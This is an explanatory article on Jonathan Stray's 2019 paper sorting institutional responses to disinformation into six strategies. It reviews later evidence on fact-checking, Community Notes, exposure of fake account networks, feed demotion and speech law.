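# Jonathan Stray's "Institutional Counter-disinformation Strategies in a Networked Democracy" (2019)

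## The paper, the three institutions it studied and its six strategies

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive others. Misinformation is a broader term that covers false or misleading information whether or not anyone means to deceive. Governments, technology companies and journalists have built defences against disinformation. In *Institutional Counter-disinformation Strategies in a Networked Democracy*, Stray (2019) sorted these defences into six strategies and asked whether each one works and is acceptable in a democracy.

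Jonathan Stray had a background in both computer science and journalism. In 2019 he worked at Columbia Journalism School in New York, and he had written an essay on propaganda two years earlier.

In the years after the 2016 US presidential election, Russian activity on American social media made disinformation a concern for legislators and engineers. In February 2018 the US Department of Justice indicted thirteen Russian operatives over the campaigns of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake American accounts. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called the indictment the most in-depth research to date on how the operation worked internally.

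Stray's paper was a contribution to the *International Workshop on Misinformation, Computational Fact-Checking and Credible Web*, which met in San Francisco on 14 May 2019 as part of that year's Web Conference. It fills pages 1020–1025 of the proceedings, according to dblp, a bibliography of computer science. The organisers capped papers at six pages with references included, and Stray has 59 references, so three institutions and six strategies share very little room. The organisers also preferred computational work. Most of the nine accepted papers in the workshop's *Program* fit that preference (one ranks sentences by how much they need a fact-check, another compares partisan bots), while Stray's is an exercise in classification. The account of it here rests on the abstract, the reference list and a summary for general readers that Stray published as *What tools do we have to combat disinformation?*

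### The question and the method

Stray asks how an organised response to disinformation should proceed in a democratic society and what strategies are available. He lists the tactics used by three existing organisations (the European Union's East StratCom Task Force, Facebook and the Chinese government) and groups similar tactics into strategies. He then discusses each strategy's efficacy, or whether it works, and its legitimacy, by which he means how well it fits the values of an open society.

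A strategy can be effective without being acceptable in a democracy, so both criteria are needed. A government that deletes a rumour from every website in the country may well stop it, but few supporters of democracy would want their own government to have that power.

The six strategies are feasible because institutions already use them, but they also reflect those institutions' habits. Media literacy teaching, for example, has no obvious place among them, although the workshop's organisers named education as a necessary part of any success against misinformation. Grants to independent news outlets have no obvious place either, although they are part of the Task Force's own mandate.

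Stray also says at the outset that the work "is not about defining 'disinformation'". For Stray, deciding which speech is harmful is a problem with millennia of history, and which narratives are false is itself one of the major political fights of the time, so a paper that had to settle these questions first would never get to the methods.

That is reasonable for a six-page paper, and later work suggests the definition would have changed anyway. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) argues that focusing only on false content is too narrow, because a campaign can contain no false statements and still mislead people by faking popularity or consensus.

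But this choice has a drawback, because the three institutions are fighting different things. The Task Force uses an EU definition, which covers verifiably false or misleading information that someone creates and spreads for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. It excludes honest errors, satire and clearly labelled partisan commentary. Facebook's 2017 definition, quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Misinformation about Disinformation* (2021), also depends on intent but is broader. It includes false-flag operations and the knowing amplification of "biased or misleading information", which need not be false. In China the state decides what counts as a harmful rumour, even though the rumours are often about the state itself.

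So when Stray asks whether a strategy is effective, the answer depends on what the strategy is meant to counter. A tool could be effective at suppressing true reports of a chemical spill. Legitimacy depends even more on the missing definition of disinformation, though the degree varies by strategy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) treats the removal of inauthentic accounts as more or less politically neutral, while a counter-messaging campaign that relies on stories and emotional appeals can be hard to tell from ordinary political advocacy. Refuting a claim requires deciding whether it is true, but an account can be shown to be fake without judging the truth of its posts.

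### The three institutions around 2019

The East StratCom Task Force is a small team inside the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. EU foreign ministers prompted its creation at a special meeting in January 2015, early in the conflict in Ukraine. In March, the heads of government asked for a plan against Russia's disinformation campaigns. The team reached full strength on 1 September 2015, according to the German federal government.

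According to the EEAS's *Questions and Answers about the East StratCom Task Force*, the task force's mandate is to promote EU policies in countries to the EU's east, such as Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova; to strengthen the media there and in the member states; and to improve the EU's ability to forecast and respond to disinformation from outside.

It was tiny for an institution with that brief. RFE/RL's *EU's Counterpropaganda Effort To 'Get Budget Boost'*, a news report from November 2017, describes a staff of fourteen who had until then worked with about €200,000 from a general communications budget. It then received its own budget, which by EEAS figures was €1.1 million in 2018, €3 million in 2019 and €4 million in 2020. The staff barely grew, reaching sixteen by March 2021.

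The Task Force's best-known product is EUvsDisinfo, a public database in which staff record and answer individual pro-Kremlin claims. A weekly newsletter, the Disinformation Review, draws on the same monitoring. The database had passed 6,000 cases by August 2019. Ruohonen (2021), in *A Few Observations About State-Centric Online Propaganda*, counted 11,397 cases between January 2015 and March 2021 and found that Russian was their most common language. Ruohonen sees this as partial support for the idea that much of the material was meant for audiences in Russia, but cautions that Russian-speaking minorities elsewhere in Europe are also targets.

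Stray calls the Task Force a "government counter-propaganda agency". The EEAS denies that the team engages in counter-propaganda. It says the team explains EU policy and exposes disinformation, and does not work with platforms on removing content. Stray's label still seems fair for a government body that both answers hostile claims and promotes its own side's policies, a combination that critics have challenged. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors credited the database with raising awareness of Russian disinformation but questioned its independence and ultimate purpose.

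In 2018, a year before Stray's paper, three Dutch news outlets sued because the Task Force's database had listed some of their articles as disinformation, in part due to a translation error. The Dutch parliament passed a motion to press for an end to the Task Force's funding. The outlets dropped the case after the Task Force withdrew the articles and changed the wording it uses about outlets. By 2021 the database carried a disclaimer, which Ruohonen quotes, that an entry does not necessarily mean an outlet "has intentionally sought to disinform". This is consistent with the EU's definition, since an outlet can unknowingly repeat a falsehood that someone else invented to deceive. But the disclaimer also shows how hard it is for an agency to establish intent in individual cases, even when intent is a large part of its definition.

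The Task Force is still operating in 2026. EEAS (2025) also lists three newer task forces, which cover the Western Balkans, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. The Task Force's database held more than 19,500 cases by the end of 2025, according to EEAS (2026).

Facebook is the paper's example of what platforms can do. Unlike the Task Force, it owns the place where people meet the false claim, so it can act on the claim itself as well as talk about it. After the 2016 election, the company began to pay outside fact-checkers, lowered the rank of stories they had marked false, and made political advertisers in the United States confirm who they were. It also took down networks of accounts for what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. In *Disinformation's Spread*, the researcher Starbird (2019) acknowledged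 that the large companies had begun to act on such networks, but found them often not open enough about the problem or not motivated enough to fix it. Alex Leavitt, a Facebook researcher, gave a keynote at the workshop where Stray presented. Leavitt's abstract covers three years of rapid product changes and lists definitions among the core difficulties.

The third case is what Stray calls the Chinese information regime, the filters, state media, paid commenters and police powers that together determine what people in China see online. The Great Firewall blocks Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, as AidData's *Background Research* describes, and the state also conducts close digital surveillance and spends heavily on propaganda.

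Stray says he includes China in a paper about democracies because its system, "a marvel of networked information control", raises questions about what a democracy should and should not do. The comparison also adds an institution that can both remove content and make law, whereas the Task Force cannot remove anything and Facebook cannot make law. But China's results are hard to apply to democracies. A method may work there because no independent newspaper or court can get in the way, and a democracy could not adopt the method without also adopting that condition.

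It is awkward to call the Chinese government a counter-disinformation organisation. Three months after the workshop, Facebook and Twitter announced that accounts originating in China had acted together to portray Hong Kong's protesters as violent and extreme (Conger, 2019, *Facebook and Twitter Say China Is Spreading Disinformation in Hong Kong*). This put two of Stray's three cases, Facebook and the Chinese government, on opposite sides of the same incident. Stray can still keep China on the list because the paper classifies methods without judging who is right, but anyone who takes the list as advice has to consider that question.

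None of the three institutions Stray studied is a newsroom, although journalists routinely refute false claims. He treats the press mainly as a condition, asking how each strategy fares in a democracy with an open internet and a free press. Where the press is free, nobody can order every outlet to refute an item, ignore it or publish something else. Stray's summary also lists journalists among the Americans who had started separate efforts, along with the State Department, the Defense Department, academics and technologists. Because he did not study a newsroom, the six strategies leave out silence, which an editor must consider when first deciding whether to mention a false rumour.

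### The six strategies

| Strategy | What the institution does | What happens to the false item |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation (also debunking or rebuttal) | States publicly that a claim is false, and why | It stays up, and an answer exists |
| Exposure of inauthenticity | Shows that a source is not who or what it pretends to be | It stays up, and its source loses credit |
| Alternative narrative | Offers a different account in place of the false one, beyond a mere denial | It stays up, with a competitor |
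| Algorithmic filter manipulation | Raises or lowers an item's rank in search results or feeds | It stays up, and fewer people see it |
| Speech law | Penalises some kinds of speech or sets conditions on them, for example by fines or required disclaimers | It may stay up, at a cost to someone |
| Censorship | Removes material from public view | It disappears |

Stray uses two of these terms broadly. Algorithmic filter manipulation includes raising the rank of an accurate article as well as demoting content. Censorship includes removal by a private platform under its own rules, though many Americans would use the word only for governments.

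The categories also partly overlap. Stray separates speech laws from censorship because a law can restrict speech without removing it. But Stray's example of a speech law is Germany's, which does rely on removal, since it fines platforms that fail to take down Nazi-related material within 24 hours. The six strategies are probably best read as tools that an institution can combine.

### One rumour, six responses

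In March 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, a rumour spread through China that iodised table salt protects against radiation, and shoppers cleared the shelves. The rumour figures in the paper's reference list. Suppose that a network of fake accounts had spread it, run by a salt wholesaler with stock to sell. (The wholesaler and the fake accounts are an invention for illustration, and so is the exercise that follows. Neither is Stray's.)

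A health ministry that chose *refutation* would announce that the salt does not work, because it contains so little iodine that an adult would have to eat kilograms of it to match a single iodine tablet. The announcement would give shoppers a reason not to buy salt only if they trusted the ministry.

With *exposure of inauthenticity*, the platform or a newspaper would publish evidence that several hundred of the accounts belong to one wholesaler. This would discredit the accounts but would not address the rumour's claims about chemistry. People who heard the rumour from a real person, such as an aunt, would have no reason to change their minds.

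An *alternative narrative* would start from what frightened people want to know, which is how to be safe. Officials could acknowledge that the rumour is partly true, because iodine tablets protect the thyroid gland against one kind of radioactive fallout. They could then explain that doctors give the tablets to people near an accident, and that radiation readings in Chinese cities are normal.

Under *algorithmic filter manipulation*, the platform would rank posts about salt and radiation lower in the feed and put the radiation readings at the top. Anyone who searched far enough could still find the demoted posts, and the people who wrote them might never notice the change.

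A *speech law* might fine people who spread false health claims for profit, or require a disclaimer on posts a seller has paid for. Either rule could be enforced against the wholesaler if someone could identify them, but probably not until long after the salt had sold out.

*Censorship* would delete the posts. If the platform found them by searching for "salt" and "radiation" together, it would also delete posts asking whether the story was true and posts by chemists explaining that it was not.

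The wholesaler's posts are disinformation, while the aunt's message is misinformation, even if it repeats them word for word. Refutation and the alternative narrative respond to both at once. Demotion and deletion also affect both if the platform targets the wording. Only exposure and a law based on motive would treat the wholesaler and the aunt differently.

If the rumour were instead that a local reactor had leaked, and it were true, the platform could demote or delete the posts as successfully as before. The ministry could still publish a refutation, though it would be lying. The truth of the rumour changes whether anyone ought to do these things, but the table can't be used to decide that because it describes the tools without regard to what they are used on.

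## Refutation, exposure and alternative narratives

When an institution refutes a claim, exposes its source or offers a different account, people can still find the claim. That makes these strategies relatively easy for a democracy to accept, but it also means they work only if people hear the response and believe it.

### Refutation

Stray has few doubts that refutation is legitimate. In his 2019 summary, he calls it simply "more speech" and claims that it works best when an institution does it consistently over the long term.

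Stray was much gloomier about debunking two years earlier, in a February 2017 essay on propaganda. He used the heading "Debunking doesn't work" and suggested that few things could be more pointless than telling people they have heard something wrong. A long series of experiments seemed to show that corrections rarely change beliefs, and he feared that repeating a lie to refute it might even reinforce it.

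Much of the pessimism of those years came from the *backfire effect*, in which a correction leaves people believing a falsehood more firmly than before. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had them. If most corrections had this effect, fact-checkers would do better not to publish them.

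Most corrections do not backfire. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people in five experiments, deliberately including the polarized issues where a backfire seemed most likely. Participants read misleading statements by American politicians of both main parties, and none of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

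Stray cites this study in the 2019 paper, so it may have changed his mind. But he does not say so in the summary, and early results were public before he wrote the essay. In November 2016 Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, described a version of the study with 8,100 people and 36 topics, in which only the correction about Iraq's weapons backfired. Stray's view also changed less than it appears, because in 2019 he still thought a bare denial was less effective than an alternative narrative.

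Stray's worry about repeating the lie has not held up well either. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), the only clear demonstration of that danger was an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts.

Research still supports the *continued influence effect*, in which people keep relying on misinformation in their reasoning after someone has corrected it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) describes corrections as effective, but generally only partly so. The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reaches the same view from meta-analyses and adds that debunking works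 best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

Recent evidence mostly supports Stray's more interesting claim, which is about persistence. *Time Is the Fire in Which Message Effects Burn* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments that followed 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed their beliefs immediately, but most of the effect faded within two weeks unless the researchers sent reminders. A single refutation that worked at first can therefore look useless a month later.

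Repeated fact-checks may also teach people to spot misinformation that they haven't seen corrected. In South Africa, Jeremy Bowles and colleagues sent people biweekly fact-checks over WhatsApp for six months, as short texts or podcasts. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, participants got better at spotting new political and health misinformation, especially when the researchers paid them to follow the material. Few people outside an experiment have that incentive, so an ordinary subscription probably does less. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), however, conversations with an AI system weakened false beliefs but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

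Vaccine rumours are a hard case for refutation because health officials want to change what people do as well as what they believe. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced misperceptions about vaccines without necessarily making people more willing to get vaccinated. The paper also warns that a correction might persuade its readers but still help the rumour spread if hostile users share it to attack it, an effect that experiments on individuals would miss. It reports an uneven decline and no backfire for a Japanese rumour on X about vaccine "shedding" (the idea that vaccinated people give off something harmful).

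### Meta's fact-checkers and their replacement

Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran one of the world's largest refutation programmes, which began in December 2016. Meta's systems flagged suspicious posts using signals such as user feedback and how fast a post was spreading, and outside fact-checkers chose which to investigate. Meta then decided whether to label the post, show it to fewer people or remove it. Meta spent more than $100 million on the programme, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fact-checking historian Lucas Graves weighs in on Meta's decision* (2025).

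On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of the programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Users would write the corrections instead, through Community Notes, which Meta modelled on X's system of the same name.

Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agreed with Zuckerberg's critics that the decision was political, but argued that the programme had been struggling anyway. They thought the fact-checkers usually identified falsehoods correctly, but mostly failed to win the trust of the people who saw the most falsehoods, and were never numerous or fast enough to matter much.

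On accuracy, Stray and Sneider cite an MIT study that compared professional fact-checkers' ratings with those of politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The ratings differed little, as they had in an earlier study. This is good evidence that the verdicts were fair, but weaker evidence about the choice of what to check, which Meta left to the fact-checkers. Someone can be right about every claim and still pick mostly one party's claims. Stray and Sneider answer that there was more misinformation on the right to begin with, so even a fair programme would have corrected conservatives more often.

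In a 2019 Pew survey, Republicans in particular tended to think fact-checkers were biased, and a 2023 study found that fact-checks were 52% more likely to backfire when they came from a political opponent. The 52% is a relative figure, so it could describe a small increase in something rare. Distrust may also weaken corrections less than these findings suggest, since conservatives in Wood and Porter's experiments heeded corrections almost as often as liberals did. Outside an experiment, though, people who distrust fact-checkers can choose not to read them.

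In January 2020, all of Facebook's American fact-checking partners together completed only 302 checks, or about ten a day. PolitiFact did 54 of them, and finished only nine within a day of the post going up and 23 within a week.

Fact-checkers rejected Zuckerberg's charge of bias. In ABC News' *No more fact-checking for Meta*, Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, attributed it to people who want to lie without contradiction. Neil Brown, president of Poynter, which owns PolitiFact, said that Meta had always set the rules and that "fact-checkers never censored anything." Stray and Sneider would agree with much of this. They too blame the platforms for some of the most controversial decisions, such as Facebook's suppression of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. But neither reply explains how to win back readers who have stopped trusting fact-checkers.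 Stray and Sneider thought the obvious step was for fact-checking organisations to visibly employ conservatives, but guessed that polarization had made this nearly impossible.

Brown's defence also shows the limits of the "more speech" argument. Writing a fact-check is more speech, but under Meta's programme a fact-check could lead the company to demote the post. Demotion is a different strategy and needs a different justification.

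Community Notes tries to choose corrections that people will trust. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's as helpful or not. According to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board (a body Meta created to review its content decisions), an algorithm then shows a note only if enough people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

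Stray and Sneider thought such a system might achieve both the scale and the trust that fact-checkers had not. They cited experiments in which people on both sides of politics found notes more trustworthy than plain misinformation flags. They also acknowledged that the system was slow. On X, a note typically appeared 15 hours after the post, when 80% of the reposts had already happened. One study estimated that notes reduced reposts of misinformation by about 11% overall.

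By September 2026, Meta's version of Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published more than 50,000 notes, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). That is roughly ninety notes a day over a year and a half, well above the ten or so fact-checks a day of January 2020. But Mündges also compares the notes with fact-checking in the European Union, where the programme continued and Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025. The gap is probably due to duplicates. Once a fact-checker has refuted a claim, Meta's software can label every copy it finds, while under Community Notes each copy needs its own note and its own round of voting.

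Notes also appear on different posts from fact-checks. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% for X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's, and that on a given day it labelled twice as many posts as the old American programme had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, since it takes the fact-checkers' choices as the standard. But a refutation system that mostly misses vaccine and election claims has a serious gap, and the voting rule may be part of the cause, because opponents seldom agree on such claims.

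Notes also don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

The volunteers have not made professional fact-checkers unnecessary either. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) estimates that about a third of notes on X cite a fact-checking source. Yet *Community Notes* (2025) reports that 30% of fact-checking organisations expected to produce less after Meta's decision, and that 8% thought they might close. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, aiming to replace fact-checkers there too. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that the Oversight Board urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement.

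### Exposure of inauthenticity

Stray uses "inauthenticity" to mean networks of bots (automated accounts posing as people), astroturfing (organised campaigns posing as spontaneous popular movements) and undisclosed agendas or conflicts of interest. He regards exposing the source as the obvious response to all of these. In his summary he does not separately judge whether exposure is legitimate, but it is easy to defend, because readers learn something true about who is talking to them and can judge the message for themselves.

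Facebook's ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies to accounts that work together in disguise, whatever they post. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (2022), for example, Meta announced that it had taken down two covert networks. It traced the Russian one to two companies, Structura National Technologies and Social Design Agency, and published technical clues to help others find related activity. In Stray's terms, publishing the names is exposure and deleting the accounts is censorship, so when such a network shrinks, it is hard to tell which of the two caused the decline.

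The rule does little against real people who coordinate openly. Suppose that five hundred members of a campaign group agree at a public meeting to post the same false claim about a vaccine, each under their own name. An investigator would have nothing to expose, since neither their identities nor their coordination is hidden. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, argue that real information operations have a participatory side, so sincere people can end up doing much of the spreading. Exposing the operators may not change those people's minds. The rule can also catch the wrong people. Dissidents who hide their names from the police while jointly publicising a massacre are coordinated and, in a sense, inauthentic, and exposing them could get them killed.

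There is much less evidence on whether exposure changes beliefs than there is on refutation. Participants in the correction experiments were told that a claim was false, not that its source was fake. Exposure may have some effect because misinformation is more persuasive when its source seems authoritative, and exposure removes that advantage. But in the 2017 essay Stray drew on work by Christopher Paul of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which suggests that a source can contradict itself repeatedly and stay credible as long as other cues make it look trustworthy. The continued influence effect is another reason for caution, since people who have drawn conclusions from a fake account's posts may keep them after learning that the account was fake.

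Exposure has a poor record of deterring determined states. Researchers described the China-linked network Spamouflage in 2019, and in April 2026 DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found it targeting elections for the Tibetan parliament-in-exile. In March 2026, DFRLab reported that the outlet Gagauznews had renamed itself Media Pulse Moldova, an easy change to make, and gone on spreading content under sanctions. But DFRLab judged that Spamouflage's reach among Tibetans was limited, and years of exposure and removal may be part of the reason. An operation that has to keep starting again with no followers is still running, but it is probably worth less to whoever pays for it.

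### Alternative narratives

Stray's case for alternative narratives rests on memory experiments, and the 2017 essay describes the classic one. Participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They learn that someone had improperly stored flammable chemicals in the building, and most infer that the chemicals caused the fire. Some participants then read that there were no flammable chemicals after all. When asked whether the warehouse held such chemicals, these participants can correctly answer no. But when asked separately what caused the fire, they may still blame the chemicals.

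The usual explanation is that people update the fact but not what they inferred from it. If a correction rules out the cause of the fire without offering another, they fall back on the only cause they have. A report that an arsonist started the fire would give them a replacement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* concludes from decades of research that people need a coherent alternative explanation before a falsehood stops influencing them.

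The 2017 essay combined this advice with a recommendation to avoid mentioning the falsehood at all. In its example, a headline in which Barack Obama affirms that he is a Christian is supposed to persuade better than one in which he denies being a Muslim. But *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, a 2025 study with diverse samples of Americans, found that corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because people were then better at remembering that there had been a correction. So an institution should supply the true story, but it can also name the false one. In practice, this makes a good refutation hard to distinguish from a good alternative narrative.

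Stray's other source for the strategy is China, which points to something quite different. The essay describes a study by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who used thousands of leaked emails in which paid commenters reported on their posts to the government to build a model that could recognise such posts elsewhere. They then checked the model by asking suspected commenters directly, and nearly 60% of the paid ones admitted posting for the government.

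King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year. Very few argued with anyone. Most cheered for China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. The comments came in bursts around political events and emergencies such as riots and a rail explosion. The researchers inferred that the aim was to distract the public and change the subject.

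In the essay, Stray took this to suggest that a government can get its message out without ever engaging its critics. That goes further than the evidence, since a count of posts and an inference about their purpose do not show that readers were distracted. The warehouse experiment does not show this either. An alternative narrative works by giving people another answer to the question that the falsehood answered, such as what started the fire. The Chinese commenters instead try to stop people from thinking about the explosion, and offer no other account of it.

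This difference helps distinguish a democracy's counter-narrative from propaganda. A counter-narrative must be true, but truth is not enough, because a flood of accurate good news after a rail disaster could still serve to distract people from the disaster. A counter-narrative that a democracy can defend should also address what people are asking about.

Counter-messaging should also carry its author's name, but democracies have not always done this. The South China Morning Post reported on research by the analytics firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory into more than 200 deceptive accounts that promoted pro-Western narratives in the Middle East and Central Asia, and said that the United States and the United Kingdom were behind them. The platforms removed the accounts. Even if every post had been true, the operation would still have hidden its source and given hostile governments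 an easy reply to the next Western complaint about fake accounts. The East StratCom Task Force, whatever its other faults, publishes under the EU's name.

Limits on addressing a government's own citizens are harder to draw. For decades the United States treated the Smith–Mundt Act of 1948 as a bar on distributing its foreign broadcasts at home, and it relaxed the rule in 2013. Such a bar is meant to keep a government from using public money to persuade the voters who are supposed to judge it. But a ban on all official persuasion would also stop a health ministry from calming a panic over salt, and foreign and domestic audiences are hard to separate online, where people in the Netherlands can read a website meant for Ukraine. A narrower limit may be more workable, under which officials can tell their own citizens what is safe to eat but should be far more reluctant to run campaigns about their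 own record.

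## Demotion, speech laws, censorship and the problem of coordination

When people may not read an institution's rebuttal, the institution can act against the false item or whoever spreads it. It can make the item harder to find, attach a legal penalty to it, or delete it. These methods affect even people who would never open a fact-check, but they also hide material from readers who didn't ask for that, so they need a stronger justification than refutation does.

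### Algorithmic filter manipulation

Stray calls demotion "a truly new way of countering disinformation" and attributes it to the rise of platforms. Facebook builds a different page for each user and can move an item down on all of them while the item stays online. Newspaper editors have always been able to make a story less prominent by printing it on page 14, but every reader gets the same edition, anyone can check it, and rival papers can still put the story on the front page.

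A feed scores each post's relevance to each user and shows the highest-scoring posts first. A platform demotes a post by lowering its score. Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes several triggers for demotion, which since April 2025 apply outside the United States. If a fact-checker rates a post False or Altered, Meta sharply reduces its distribution, and it makes a smaller reduction for Partly False. Software applies the same rating to near-identical copies. Meta may also temporarily demote an unreviewed post if a classifier predicts, from signals such as disbelieving comments, that it is false. When a page or group repeatedly shares false material, Meta demotes all of its posts, true or false, for 90 days.

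Here is how this might work during the salt panic. The numbers are invented, and so is the rule that the platform multiplies scores.

| Post | Original score | Adjustment | Final score | Place in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photos | 90 | None | 90 | Stays 1st |
| "Salt protects against radiation" (rated False) | 80 | × 0.2 | 16 | Falls from 2nd to 5th |
| A football result | 60 | None | 60 | Rises from 3rd to 2nd |
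| An exaggerated fallout map (rated Partly False) | 50 | × 0.6 | 30 | Stays 4th |
| Official radiation readings | 30 | × 1.5 | 45 | Rises from 5th to 3rd |

Someone who closes the app after three posts now sees the official readings and misses the rumour. But if the rumour had started with a score of 500 for a devoted follower of the salt wholesaler, the same demotion would cut it to 100 and it would still top that person's feed. If platforms do multiply scores like this, demotion is least effective for the people most interested in the rumour.

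### How much demotion reduces reach

Facebook claimed in 2018 that rating a story false cut its future views by about 80%. Outside researchers have found smaller effects, though they measured different things.

*Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* examined accounts that had shared at least two false links within 90 days, the threshold for penalties according to a Facebook employee. It compared engagement (likes, shares and comments) during these periods with engagement at other times. The median drop was 31% per post for 138 Facebook groups, and 41% and 47% per article for two sets of websites. Groups that had publicly complained about reduced distribution lost only 16%. The researchers could not see how many people viewed a post and had to infer when Facebook was penalising an account, so they thought they had probably underestimated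 the effect.

Total engagement with these groups and websites was harder to reduce. Engagement with the groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites fell from mid-2020, but it fell in the same way on Twitter, which had no fact-checking partnership, so Facebook's policy was probably not the cause. Groups that knew about the penalty kept posting about as often, and about 10% of their links still led to unreliable sites. An administrator could also cancel a strike by deleting the offending post.

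*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) used a better comparison. One of the researchers worked for 18 months as a fact-checker at AFP, which let the team compare stories that AFP checked with similar ones that its editors discussed but did not check. Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation on Facebook by about 8%, and the effect came entirely from stories rated False. It also more than doubled the rate at which users deleted their posts, and made them less likely to share misinformation later. The 8% reduction therefore reflects users' reactions to the fact-check as well as any demotion.

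Timing could explain much of the gap between 80% and 8%. If a post has already had 90% of its views by the time it is rated, cutting the remaining views by 80% prevents only 8% of the total. Posts that repeat the claim in new words may also escape the software that looks for copies. Demotion probably reduces the reach of the posts a platform catches, but not by much if the platform catches them late.

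Financial penalties also seem to miss some offenders. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), by the nonprofit What To Fix, examined 290 Facebook pages that fact-checkers had each flagged at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. It found that Meta's measures failed to keep repeat offenders out of the company's monetization programs.

### Does Meta still demote false posts?

When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, it also stopped demoting fact-checked posts for users there, with the possible exception of some hoaxes, such as commercial ones. Elsewhere, such posts "may" still lose distribution, according to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many of its foreign contracts until the end of the year, often for much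 less money, and had softened its public language about penalties. The programme also continues in Latin America while Meta tests Community Notes there, according to Loupia's *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026). Meta has given no timeline for ending it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). So in late 2026, Meta may demote a false post for readers in France but not for readers in Texas.

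### When demotion amounts to censorship

A demoted post is still public, so demotion is not censorship in Stray's sense. But few people are likely to see a post ranked below 4,000 others. A reasonable test is whether people who want the post can still get it. If a platform stops recommending a post to strangers but still shows it to the author's followers and to anyone who searches for it, the author has lost only free publicity. If even followers can't find it, the platform has come close to removing it.

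Meta's demotion of political content is a hard case. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, describes how the company announced in February 2021 that it would show less political content in feeds, extended this worldwide by July 2022 and reversed course in January 2025. He studies the effect on Italian members of parliament, whose posts were liable to lose reach because they were political, whether or not they were true. Meta could do this without deleting posts or accusing politicians of lying, which makes demotion attractive to a company that wants to avoid an argument but worrying for anyone who depends on being heard.

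Notifying authors would help, since they cannot object to a demotion they don't know about. Meta notifies people who have shared a fact-checked post, and lets the managers of pages and groups see how fact-checks affect them. It doesn't describe any such notice for posts that its software demotes based on a prediction. The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires platforms to tell users when the visibility of their posts is restricted, and why. Readers don't get these notices, so they cannot tell what is missing from their feeds.

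A platform can also let readers choose whether fact-checked posts are demoted, which is much easier to defend against a charge of censorship than compulsory demotion. Media Matters, a left-leaning American group that monitors conservative media, criticised Meta for letting users switch off demotion before the 2024 election. The group saw the option as a retreat from moderation, which is fair, because the people most drawn to false stories are probably the most likely to use it.

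### Speech laws in the United States and Germany

Stray writes that the US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment generally protects lying, with defamation and fraud as the major exceptions. In the leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime. Four justices suggested that the government could instead publish a database of real recipients, which in Stray's terms is refutation rather than a speech law. Two more agreed only that this law went too far. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law against lying about medals to gain money or other benefits. American legislators can therefore punish some lies, but mainly those that cause a specific harm, which false political rumours rarely do.

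Stray cites a European Commission expert group that in 2018 recommended against trying to regulate disinformation. That is broadly right, though part of the group's advice was that companies should first adopt a voluntary code, and that the Commission should review the results before considering anything further. Companies signed such a code later that year and agreed to report on their own progress.

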